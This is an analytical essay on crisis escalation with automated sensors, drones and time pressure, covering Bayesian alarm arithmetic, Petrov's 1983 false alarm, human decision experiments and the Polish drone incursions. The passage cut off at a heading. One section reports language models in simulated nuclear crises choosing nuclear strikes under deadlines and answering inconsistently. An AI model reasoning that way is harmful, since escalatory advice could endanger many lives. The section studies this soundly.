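Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives the way to combine an earlier belief with new evidence. Suppose a sensor catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of the occasions when there is no attack. After an alarm,

probability of attack = (prior × 0.99) ÷ [(prior × 0.99) + ((1 − prior) × 0.01)]

where the prior is the probability of an attack before the alarm.

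In peacetime, the prior probability of an attack on any given occasion might be 1 in 10,000. A million occasions would include 100 attacks. The sensor would catch 99 of them, but it would also give about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm therefore means only about a 1% chance of attack, and the duty officer is right to suspect a fault.

In a crisis the prior might be 1 in 100. A million occasions would then include 10,000 attacks, and the sensor would give 9,900 true alarms and 9,900 false ones. The same sensor's alarm now means a 50% chance of attack. A government with an action threshold of 20% would wait in the first case and strike in the second. With any prior above about 1 in 400, a single alarm would be enough to cross that threshold.

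Suppose the government then checks a second, independent sensor that is just as good, and it detects nothing. That sensor would miss a real attack only 1% of the time, so the probability of an attack falls from 50% back to about 1%. Out of 200 crisis alarms, about 100 would be false, and a government that struck at every alarm would start 100 needless fights. If it struck only if the second sensor also detected an attack, it would start one needless fight and fail to respond to one of the 100 real attacks.

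In a crisis, a commander who has no time for a second check has to decide on less evidence. If the second sensor takes a minute to report, the base in the earlier example can wait for it when it has 200 seconds' warning, but with only 40 seconds the commander has to decide at 50%.

The second check is less useful if the sensors share a weakness. A hundred drones running the same software may all mistake the same glint for a rocket, so their agreement is little better evidence than one drone's report. A sensor that often misses small, low-flying drones also provides little reassurance when it detects nothing. If it catches only half of them, a negative reading lowers the probability from 50% to about 34%.

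A crisis can also make the first alarm less reliable. More aircraft fly near the border, crews are tired, and each side jams the other's radars. Suppose the chance of attack before the alarm is 1 in 100. If the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 5%, an alarm means about a 17% chance of attack, which is below the 20% threshold. An officer who still relied on the peacetime error rate would overestimate the danger threefold.

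### How one alert leads to another

Besides revising their estimates, governments in a crisis move ships and aircraft closer to the rival, which shortens warning time. They also loosen the rules of engagement, the orders that set when a force may fire. After Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the American frigate USS Stark in May 1987, the US Navy made it clearer to captains in the Gulf that they need not wait to be hit before firing. The USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner 14 months after the Stark attack.

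Commanders can loosen the rules for automated weapons by changing a setting. Suppose a battery has two independent sensors, each as good as the one described above, and the prior probability of an attack is 1 in 100.

| Rule for firing | Share of real attacks it fires at | Chance of firing when there is no attack | Chance that a shot answers a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must give an alarm | 98% | 0.01% | 99% |
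| The first sensor's alarm is enough | 99% | 1% | 50% |
| Either sensor's alarm is enough | 99.99% | 2% | 34% |

By switching from the strictest rule to the loosest, the commander catches two more attacks in every hundred but fires about 200 times as often when there is no attack. The commander may still think this worthwhile if a missed attack would sink a ship. But the rival sees only that the battery has started firing.

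In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), the American political scientist Paul Bracken worried about how the two superpowers' precautions would interact. Each side's warning system monitored the other's forces, so if one side went on alert, the other would detect it and go on alert too. He compared this with the mobilisations of 1914.

Suppose neither government plans to attack, but each triples its estimate of the chance of an attack whenever the other raises its alert. After three such steps, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 has risen to 27 in 10,000, and one alarm from the first sensor means a 21% chance of attack. After a fourth step, the same alarm means a 45% chance.

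Part of this rise would be an error in reasoning. A government should triple its estimate only if a rival planning an attack would be three times as likely to take that step as a merely frightened one. Frightened states also disperse aircraft and send ships to sea. If the rival raised its alert only in response to the government's own, the move is very weak evidence of the rival's plans, but staffs under pressure may treat it as new evidence.

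The political scientist Scott Sagan documented real cases of this kind in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), his study of American nuclear accidents. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no practice alerts during the crisis, so they believed war had begun. An officer stopped them on the runway.

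Two days later an American U-2 spy plane strayed over the Soviet Far East. The fighters that took off from Alaska to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because the higher alert called for them. In a quiet month, the same navigation error would have led to a diplomatic protest. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who studied both superpowers' command systems, pointed out that measures for carrying out a launch order quickly can also weaken the safeguards against a mistaken or unauthorised launch.

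None of these incidents started a war. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* notes that accidents have often raised tension between countries without leading to escalation, and that nuclear powers have spent heavily on preventing them. An alert can calm a crisis if it disperses forces, because their owner then has less reason to hurry. Alert measures are most likely to do harm when they move weapons closer to the rival or let them fire on less evidence.

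### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, reported that American missiles were heading for the Soviet Union. Relations between the two countries were already very bad, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz calls this the most prominent public example of a machine error that nearly triggered nuclear war.

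Petrov later explained that the system showed only five missiles, which made no sense to him as the start of a nuclear war. He also said that the system was new, that he did not fully trust it, and that ground radars had not confirmed the attack. Suppose that, with the crisis prior of 1 in 100, only one real attack in 20 would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms usually show just a few. The chance of an attack after the alarm is then about 5% instead of 50%.

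The sensor could not make that correction because it detected only launches and had no information about why anyone would start a war. If there is time, a person supervising an air-defence battery can ask why anyone would attack with six drones near an empty stretch of coast. Software can take this into account only if its designers thought of it.

Horowitz fears that a state which trusted a new AI warning system completely might remove officers like Petrov. It might also keep them, but automation bias could make them less likely to question the machine. Developers also have to train such a system on simulated attacks, because there have been no large nuclear attacks to learn from, so a figure such as "catches 99% of attacks" is partly a guess. Armies have far more recordings of real drones, which should make the error rates of their tactical sensors easier to measure, at least against familiar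 types.

The case is easy to overstate, because Petrov could not launch anything himself and the superiors who received his report could also have noticed that the radars showed nothing. But they would have had only minutes to do so, and they would already have had an officer's confirmation of the attack.

### Delegating authority before it is too late

Leaders who fear that a decision will come too late can make it in advance. Horowitz therefore expects states that doubt their ability to retaliate to take greater risks with automation, a point he had already made with Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). The same fear can arise in conventional war. A navy that expects to lose its ships in the first ten minutes gains little from being able to decide after that.

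The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this situation. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. According to most accounts, as Horowitz summarises them, Perimeter would contact the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. In the United States, President Eisenhower secretly gave some senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach him.

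Advance delegation can also reduce the pressure to act. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow even if the capital is destroyed can wait for a second sensor to confirm the warning. This works only if the delegated authority takes effect after a devastating attack. Authority to fire on the first warning has the opposite effect, and a swarm set to defend itself at close range needs that kind of authority.

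The main reply to the argument about fear is that leaders guard their freedom to choose. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese presidents agreed on this principle in November 2024. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* predicts that risk-averse government bureaucracies will be slow to use machine learning for anything as dangerous as nuclear operations.

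However, a ruler who wants to keep control may still take people out of the loop. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* points out that a regime afraid of a coup might prefer automated nuclear forces, because a few trusted people could run them. Governments may also automate forces, or threaten to do so, to intimidate a rival, as players in the RAND game did with their autonomy settings.

The reply is convincing for nuclear launch but much weaker for the weapons that would come into contact first in a crisis, such as armed drones on patrol and a ship's air defences, because the promises cover only nuclear weapons. A cabinet can sincerely keep the decision to go to war for itself and still leave the timing of the first shots to machines, because it regards those shots as local self-defence.

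### Human decisions against the clock

When a crew or cabinet makes the decision itself, time pressure may affect how much evidence it requires. Biggs, Pettijohn and Sherwood, in *How speed impacts threat assessment in lethal force decisions*, tested this with a model in which a person gathers information until it reaches a certain level and then decides. Hurrying people lowered that level. A crisis can therefore raise the prior, so that leaders need less new evidence, and also rush them into accepting less.

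Haste may also affect which option people choose. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer (2025), in *Shooting From the Hip*, asked 1,253 American adults to imagine leading the United States. A hostile state had massed troops on a smaller neighbour's border and ignored a demand to withdraw. The participants could continue diplomacy or order airstrikes. One group saw a timer and was asked to choose within 15 seconds, while the other had to wait 30 seconds and weigh the pros and cons. In the hurried group, 28% chose airstrikes, compared with 21% in the other.

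This effect was about as large as the effect of telling participants that they had already threatened military consequences. But every group in the experiment had a timer, so it is unclear whether haste made people more aggressive or reflection made them less so. The participants also faced an opponent with no nuclear weapons and half the strength of the US forces in the region, which made airstrikes relatively safe. Rathbun and colleagues used the time limit to bring out intuition and did not claim that real leaders decide this quickly.

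*Is hostile behavior intuitive or deliberative?* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues, 2026) included the missing comparison. In the study, 1,120 British adults played a game for money in which two people compete for a prize. If one is hostile and the other peaceful, the hostile player takes the whole prize. If both are peaceful, they share it. If both are hostile, they fight, and each ends up worse off than by giving way.

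| Time to decide | Share choosing the hostile option |
|---|---|
| No limit | 31% |
| At most 10 seconds | 40% |
| At least 60 seconds | 24% |
| At least 60 seconds, with a written reason | 22% |

The two delayed groups together were significantly less hostile than the group with no limit, although the simple delay group on its own did not differ significantly. The result for haste came from people who overran the 10 seconds. Bilancini and colleagues argue that these people felt the pressure most. These people may also have differed from the others in some way that had little to do with speed.

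Hurried players also expected more hostility from others. They chose the hostile option more often, even though expecting hostility is a reason to be peaceful in this game, where a fight is the worst outcome. If two armed rivals would each gain by shooting first, however, expecting hostility is a reason to shoot. Haste could therefore do more damage between them than in the experiment, because suspicion and impulse would both make them more likely to shoot.

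Other evidence is less alarming. *Hands up, don't shoot*, an Auburn University thesis on decisions to use deadly force, found that time pressure had no significant effect. *The Psychologist*, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes research in which time pressure encouraged experts at work to recognise familiar patterns, often accurately. An experienced radar operator may recognise an airliner faster than a novice can work out what it is. This advantage would be smallest in new situations, such as a first encounter between two swarms, because few people have relevant experience.

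*Risk, time pressure and selection effects* points out that people choose their jobs partly by how well they cope with pressure, whereas experimenters set deadlines for volunteers regardless of how well they cope. Captains and ministers may therefore handle deadlines better than volunteers do. They also have staffs to advise them, though a very short deadline can leave no time to consult them.

The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation by Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt, comes closest to putting people in a leader's position. Participants play an American president with about 15 minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles before an incoming attack destroys them. According to Princeton University, Princeton students and Washington policy professionals took part between September and December 2021. In a press report reproduced in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Kütt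 said that most people picked an escalatory option and very few decided not to respond. Weiner added that people wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway.

The simulation shows what such a decision is like, but not how much of the result comes from time pressure. The options offered also affect the choice. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* reports that many people choose not to launch when that option is explicitly listed, and that most choose some form of retaliation when it is missing. A staff officer who gives a hurried president a list of three strikes, with no option to hold back, therefore influences the decision.

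### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can simulate far more crises with language models than with people. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The study compared nine games that had no deadline except a 40-turn limit with twelve that had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Most of the games with deadlines ended in an outright victory by the deadline, and in the rest, whoever was ahead at the deadline won.

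Payne scored each action on a scale on which 100 is all-out conventional war, 450 is a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war:

| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Wins against other models, no deadline | Wins against other models, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
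| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Deadlines sharply changed GPT-5.2's behavior but hardly affected the other two models. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind and reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won. It twice reached all-out nuclear war, but both times it had chosen a lower level of escalation and the simulation's random accidents raised it to all-out war. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, also in a game with a deadline.

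GPT-5.2's opponents based their play on its earlier restraint. In one 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 and treated GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Claude had correctly identified a pattern, but it came from turns when GPT-5.2 still had time to wait. Governments make the same mistake if they use a rival's behaviour in quiet years to predict what it will do in a crisis.

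Payne's deadlines, however, are measured in turns rather than seconds or minutes, so the models had as much time to think on the last turn as on the first. The deadline instead made a loss final. The games are therefore relevant to a leader who sees a last chance slipping away, but have little bearing on a crew that has 40 seconds to identify a drone.

Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one, the instructions said that the side that struck first would probably survive and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. In another, they warned of the overthrow of the government and said that "all options must be considered". None of the scenarios without a deadline was as extreme. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, and that 21 games are too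 few for statistical confidence in every finding. A better test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, doubt that the aggression came from the models. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the game gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. The games also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and could not tell which difference mattered.

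The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues comes closer to a controlled test of wording, although it did not test deadlines. The researchers gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios, along with others on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Some versions included two extra sentences, one stating that the state's survival was at stake and the other raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. With these sentences, three of the eight models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use more often. When a model answered the same escalation question five times, with the options in random order, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions.

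Other changes in presentation can also have large effects. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulation of a dispute over Greenland, found that all eight models escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave models a fixed history of nine rounds and asked only for the tenth move, so that only the prompt's language varied. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

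These results make it hard to treat such games as evidence about people. A model has no family in the target city and no career to lose, and it was trained on a great deal of Cold War strategy. League and Dawson report that in their Napoleonic games France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened before, which suggests that the model was reproducing the historical record. Researchers can't solve the problem with more runs, because every copy of a model has the same biases. They also have no record of leaders fighting a nuclear war to compare the answers with.

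The games are better evidence about the models themselves, which may matter in a crisis if staffs use models to assess threats or draft options. A model that passed a safety test without a deadline could give very different advice under one. GPT-5.2 was the most restrained of Payne's three models until a last turn was in sight.

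## How each side can misread the other's machines

Radar can show that a drone has crossed a border, but not why. The government whose border was crossed has to judge whether somebody ordered the crossing, and that judgement largely determines whether it treats the crossing as a step towards war. With a crewed aircraft, the possible reasons are familiar: the pilot had orders, got lost or disobeyed. A drone may also cross because of its software, for reasons that even its owner may not understand.

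### Seeing a plan where there was none

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis argued that governments tend to see their rivals as more centralised and deliberate than they are. Ministers know from experience how often their own orders arrive late or go astray. They see only what the other side does, and they look for a plan that would explain it. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran's government insisted that the attack was deliberate, although American investigators traced it to a chain of errors.

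A malfunction among drones is especially easy to mistake for an order because the whole group may go wrong together. Observers normally see intent when many units do the same thing at the same time, but this is a much less reliable sign when the units share software. If one drone in a hundred strays over a border, the obvious explanation is a fault, whereas all hundred crossing at once looks like a decision, even though a single bad map file or false satellite signal could have sent them all the same way.

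Even a swarm that is working correctly can look as if it is about to attack. Suppose a patrol swarm has orders to identify an unknown frigate, and its software spreads the drones around the ship so that their cameras cover every side. A swarm preparing to attack from all directions would do the same. The frigate's captain might call the swarm's owner for an explanation, but the owner's staff may not have one, since no person chose the formation. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) gives an example from the board game Go. When DeepMind released games that its program AlphaGo had played against itself, experts described the strategies as "from an alternate dimension". An officer who knows the attack formations of human pilots might mistake such a system's harmless maneuver for an attack, or miss a real attack because the formation is unfamiliar.

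Defensive measures are ambiguous for a different reason. A navy may switch on its radars and put hundreds of defensive drones in the air because it fears a raid, or because it plans to attack and expects retaliation. As with a raised alert, the rival learns little from these steps but may treat them as strong evidence of a coming attack.

Signals of restraint can also fail if a machine receives them. When a coastguard ship fires a warning shot ahead of a crewed boat, the crew understands that the ship missed on purpose and that the next shot may hit them. Software on an uncrewed boat may register only gunfire. RAND concluded from its wargame that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, above all those meant to de-escalate. If the boat keeps coming, the coastguard may conclude that the other government has ignored its warning, when nobody in that government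 knows about it.

### Why a true accident is hard to believe

All these errors make an innocent event look deliberate. Governments also have reason to worry about the opposite error, because a state can send drones across a border on purpose and call it an accident. Drones carry no crew, so there is no captured pilot to contradict the story. The state can use such a probe to learn where the other side's radars are, how quickly its fighters take off and how its politicians react.

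Real accidents allow a rival to pass off deliberate probes as accidents. In a hypothetical example, a country has 10 accidental incursions a year and cannot tell them from probes. Its government thinks that responding forcefully to an accident would do three times as much harm as letting a probe pass. It should then tolerate every incursion until more than three-quarters of them are probes, so the rival can send 30 probes a year without provoking a forceful response. If less reliable drones caused 20 accidents a year, the rival could send 60. Once the government starts responding forcefully to probes, it will respond the same way to accidents.

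A state's claim that its drone's incursion was an accident is weak evidence, because a state that sent the drone to probe defenses would say the same. Evidence that a probing state would be reluctant to give, such as the drone's software logs, is stronger. Suppose the chance that an incursion was an accident is 50%, and that a state would hand over the logs after 20% of real accidents, since they contain military secrets, and after 5% of deliberate probes. Handing over the logs would then raise the probability of an accident to 80%, while refusing would lower it only to about 46%. An honest state can therefore do a good deal to clear itself if it is willing to give up some secrets, but a refusal is only weak evidence of guilt.

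### Three crises that turn on a misreading

Leys, then a law student at Yale, wrote five short scenarios to show how autonomous weapons might change a crisis. Three depend on how governments interpret what a machine did. The other two concern a humanitarian air campaign and the replacement of American troops in Korea by robot sentries.

In one scenario, a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish military jet in Turkey's airspace, killing prominent politicians. Russia says it doesn't know why the battery fired and suspects a fault in the targeting software. Nobody can check this. Turkey demands American military action under the NATO treaty, but Washington does not want to fight. Leys sees an advantage in the doubt: "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." Washington uses the possible malfunction as a reason to press for inspections and a withdrawal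 of the batteries instead.

This works only if the injured side accepts that there is nobody to blame. Leys himself cites a 2015 study by James Igoe Walsh, which found that people held civilian and military leaders no less responsible for bad outcomes when the weapon was autonomous. The scenario also gives the decision to Washington, although the dead are Turkish and Turkey could respond with its own air force. The excuse is just as useful if Russia is lying. That hardly matters in a single crisis, since the aim is to avoid a war, but a rival that sees the excuse succeed has a reason to use it again.

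In another scenario, a Chinese drone harasses an American F-35 fighter and its four uncrewed escorts over disputed islands in the South China Sea. One escort's software classifies the drone as a danger to the fighter. The escort is too close to shoot, so it rams the drone. Each government accuses the other of recklessness and sends more uncrewed patrols. Leys thinks autonomous weapons may make such crises more likely, but less dangerous because no pilot has died.

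The scenario's milder outcome depends partly on luck, however, because the collision takes place right beside a crewed aircraft and a piece of debris could kill the pilot. Even a death need not lead to war. Leys loosely modelled the case on the 2001 collision of an American surveillance aircraft with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, but the two governments settled the matter by diplomacy within two weeks.

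The last of the three scenarios begins when an American drone identifies a Chinese air-defence radar as a threat and attacks it. Both machines are destroyed along with their logs, so neither government can find out why they acted, and fighting follows. Before the two sides wreck each other's satellites, the United States sends out a few autonomous submersibles programmed to sink any Chinese warship they meet. Two weeks later there is a ceasefire, but the news cannot reach the submersibles, and one sinks a Chinese cruiser. Washington admits it cannot call off the others, and China abandons the talks.

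In this scenario, American leaders sincerely want to stop the attacks but cannot prove it. Leys connects this to Schelling's point that a threat works only if it comes with a believable assurance that compliance will end the harm. But the outcome depends heavily on the submersibles' orders. If Washington had told them to stop attacking after a week unless they received new instructions, the cruiser would have survived. A crewed submarine out of contact might also attack during a ceasefire, so the problem comes from lost communications and open-ended orders at least as much as from autonomy.

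Uncertainty about a first shot gives leaders a way out in the Turkish case but leads to more fighting in the case of the destroyed radar. The difference comes from the governments involved, not the machines. In the Turkish case, the government that decides does not want to fight, while in the radar case, two rivals already suspect each other. The scenarios therefore show that the prior relationship matters a great deal when an incident may have been an accident. Leys offers them as illustrations, not predictions, and proposes running the same simulated crisis with and without autonomous weapons.

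### The CSIS experiment

The CSIS games of early 2023 varied what players knew about a rival's AI. All 29 players represented Green, a nuclear power whose treaty ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups and gave both the same briefing, except for the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group knew how far Purple had built AI into its military and government, while the other knew that Purple had such systems but not how it used them.

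Purple escalated in every round, whatever the players did. CSIS had fixed its moves in advance without telling them.

| Round | What Purple did | What players chose | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Started a crisis with Orange | Three of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options | No significant difference in the kind or severity of options |
| 2 | Hit an Orange airfield and naval base with missiles, killing four Green advisers | A military response and the part of Purple's command network to attack | No significant difference in targets or in the nuclear risk players expected |
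| 3 | Struck widely, including Green's early-warning radars and bomber bases, and threatened nuclear use | A further military response | No significant difference in expected nuclear risk, but the group that did not know Purple's AI responded significantly more aggressively with conventional forces |

In the first round, both groups combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure and looked for ways to calm the crisis. Both also wanted more reconnaissance near Purple. Some players worried that Purple's automated warning systems might mistake this defensive step for preparations to attack, but they decided that the information was worth the risk. CSIS argues that software trained on past crises would rarely predict war, because wars are rare. That is plausible for a system that advises a cabinet, but less reassuring for the software on a patrol drone, because its designers have tuned it to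 detect attacks.

In the first round, the two groups chose moves of similar average severity, but the spread differed. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose 10 of the mildest options, compared with four in the other group, because they expected Purple's systems to notice even weak signals. Players who did not know chose more moderate moves (60% compared with 36%), partly to test how Purple would react. By the third round, these players argued for "escalating to de-escalate", a strong blow meant to make up for what they didn't know.

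The games were small, with about 13 players in each group, judging from the percentages. Suppose that, across many such officials, 30% would escalate when they knew the rival's AI and 60% when they did not. An experiment of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about a third of the time, so a finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a large effect. The players also discussed the crisis within their groups, so one persuasive colleague could have changed several players' answers.

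The one significant result needs to be tested in a second experiment. CSIS reports six main comparisons. If the intelligence estimate had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least one would be significant at the usual 5% level.

Purple's AI existed only as a few lines in a briefing, so no player had to decide whether a drone had malfunctioned or what a formation meant. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the experiment cannot show whether AI makes crises more or less dangerous. CSIS goes too far in concluding that AI "does not pose risks on its own", though it calls for larger games that include a rival without AI. The games do show that experienced officials who are told about a rival's algorithms still think mainly about the people in charge of them. They also give some reason to suspect that ignorance of those algorithms makes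 officials harsher once missiles have begun to land.

### The drones over Poland in September 2025

Poland's government had to judge the intent behind a drone incursion on the night of 9 September 2025. The drones began crossing into Poland at about 11.30 p.m., during a Russian attack on Ukraine with 415 drones and more than 40 missiles. Dutch and Polish fighters shot down up to four of those that entered Poland, with the last interception at 6.45 the next morning. Four airports closed, and Britain's UN delegate said that more than eight million Poles had received warnings to take shelter. No one died. The worst damage to a house came from a Polish fighter's missile, which missed its drone and went through the roof without exploding.

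Even the number of drones took a year to settle. Poland told the Security Council there had been 19, and a presidential adviser soon said 21. According to Euromaidan Press' *Poland revises drone threat assessment*, Lieutenant General Maciej Klisz later put the number at 23, some of which had flown 300 kilometres into the country. By October 2026 prosecutors had counted more than 30, according to Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026).

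Many of the drones were Gerberas, which are cheap Russian decoys. Polskie Radio's *Polish prosecutors* (2025) reported two days after the incursion began that none of the drones recovered in the Lublin region carried explosives. Klisz later said that the danger had been greater than the first assessment suggested, and Euromaidan Press ran his remarks under the headline that the drones did carry explosives. Both reports could be right if a few of the drones were armed. No account describes the drones as coordinating with one another, so the incursion was part of a mass drone raid, not a swarm attack.

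The governments disagreed openly about intent at the Security Council on 12 September. The United Nations' *Poland Airspace Breach Sparks Security Council Emergency Meeting as Allies Vow Defense* gives their positions:

- Poland said, "We know that it was not a mistake."
- Russia said that it had struck only targets in Ukraine, and that its drones could not have reached Poland because their maximum range was 700 kilometres.
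- Belarus pointed out that it had warned Poland as drones approached, which the Polish military confirmed. Its defence ministry blamed Ukrainian jamming for sending them off course.
- The United States condemned the violation of an ally's airspace "intentionally or otherwise".

Drones of a Russian type came down in Poland, so the wreckage refutes the Russian argument about range, but it does not show whether anyone sent them there deliberately. Slovenia's delegate found it hard to imagine that so many drones flew so deep into Poland by mistake. If each of the 415 drones had an independent 1% chance of straying, about four would stray on average, and 30 would be practically impossible. But Ukrainian jamming could have affected dozens of drones at once, so the number alone does not prove that the flights into Poland were planned.

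Other evidence is stronger but still ambiguous. Investigators found Polish SIM cards in some of the drones, which suggests preparation because the cards would let a drone use Polish mobile networks. But the cards might also work in western Ukraine through roaming. The British defence analysts Justin Bronk and Justin Crump considered the incursion almost certainly deliberate because of its scale. Unarmed decoys suit a probe, but Russia also sends them into Ukraine every week. Russian planners may also have routed drones close to the border without caring much whether some crossed it, which would make the incursion neither ordered nor entirely accidental.

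In October 2026 military prosecutors in Lublin closed their investigation because they could not identify those responsible, although they had established where the drones took off, according to PCh24.pl's *Zeszłoroczny atak dronów niewyjaśniony. Prokuratura umorzyła śledztwo* (2026). They also found that the Polish forces had been entitled to shoot. Prosecutors need to name a culprit, which is a higher standard than a cabinet would apply. Still, a government that had waited for their answer would have waited 13 months without learning from them who was responsible.

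Poland's leaders believed that Russia had attacked on purpose, days before a large Russian-Belarusian exercise. Within hours, Poland invoked Article 4 of the NATO treaty, under which allies consult when one of them feels threatened, but did not ask for the collective defence promised in Article 5. On 12 September NATO began Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen air defence on its eastern side. Poland also closed its border with Belarus. These steps were well short of war. It is still unknown whether Poland misread Russia, but the case suggests that believing an incursion was deliberate does not by itself lead a state to war, at least when nobody has died.

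### Later incursions into NATO states

Incursions continued that month. The Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* lists a drone over Romania on 13 September, the eleventh such case there, and three Russian MiG-31s that spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace. Estonia also requested consultations under Article 4. The MiGs had pilots, so a software fault was a much less likely explanation.

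The drones that entered the Baltic states and Finland in March and May 2026 were mostly Ukrainian or suspected to be. Ukraine had aimed them at Russian oil ports and other targets, and jamming reportedly sent some off course. Nobody had reason to think Ukraine wanted to attack its supporters, so these incidents are good evidence that drones stray into NATO territory by accident. They also make the Belarusian explanation from the previous September somewhat more plausible. Such accidents also have political consequences, as when three Ukrainian drones that entered Latvia in May contributed to a crisis in which the prime minister resigned.

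Governments have blamed the wrong country before. On 15 November 2022, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów during a Russian attack on Ukraine. Early press reports blamed Russia, but by the next day Polish and NATO leaders had concluded that it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile. A retaliatory strike on Russia in the first hours would probably have hit a country that had not fired the missile.

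In a more serious case, three Russian missiles struck south-eastern Poland on the morning of 20 November 2026, about four months after an armed Kh-101 cruise missile had exploded in the country, according to YAC News' *Russian missiles hit Poland again, Tusk rejects any accident* (2026). The defence minister first said that two of the objects were missiles and the third was most likely a jet-powered drone. Poland confirmed that all three were Kh-101s only two days later, although they were already lying on Polish soil.

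The minister was quicker to judge intent. Ukraine's allies were about to hold an exercise in Poland with several defence ministers present, and he said this suggested the timing was "no accident" (The Moscow Times, *Poland Condemns Russian 'Provocation' After 3 Airspace Violations*, 2026). Jervis's argument is a reason for caution. Russia was attacking Ukraine so frequently that a stray missile would quite often coincide with some exercise or summit. Three missiles in one morning are harder to explain as accidents, unless they shared a fault or met the same jamming.

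Russia "categorically denied" that the missiles were Russian, according to Notes from Poland's *Russia denies its missiles hit Poland* (2026), and Russian officials have denied responsibility for all such incursions. Russia did not claim a malfunction, the excuse that the Turkish scenario depends on. A government that admits a malfunction gives its rival a reason to hold back, and can offer an inspection to support the claim. A blanket denial gives up both, and it will make a later admission of a real accident harder to believe.

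Poland's response was still limited. According to Kommersant's *Польша не задействовала статью 4 Устава НАТО после прилета ракет и дрона* (2026), Poland called an emergency meeting but did not invoke Article 4, although it had done so a year earlier over mostly unarmed drones. It summoned the Russian ambassador, and NATO agreed to send an early-warning aircraft. Poland may have become used to incursions, despite having warned the Security Council against doing so, or it may have felt better protected than in 2025.

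Shooting down a single drone is not always easy. NATO fighters tried and failed twice over Lithuania that month, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026). On the night of 23 November, another Russian drone entered Poland. ABC News' *Russian drone flies into Poland during overnight strikes on Ukraine, Warsaw says* (2026) reports that commanders gave permission to shoot it down and followed it on radar throughout. They held their fire because falling wreckage could have hurt people on the ground, and after a few minutes the drone turned back east towards Ukraine.

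## Why the loss of uncrewed systems can restrain a crisis

NATO fighters shot down up to four drones over Poland in September 2025, and Russia did not retaliate. When three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonian airspace later that month, NATO aircraft intercepted them, but nobody tried to shoot them down, as MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* points out. Governments fire at drones more readily than at pilots, and they seem to mind less when they lose their own drones. If that is generally true, a crisis between uncrewed forces could involve a lot of shooting and still stay short of war.

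### Fewer reasons to hit back

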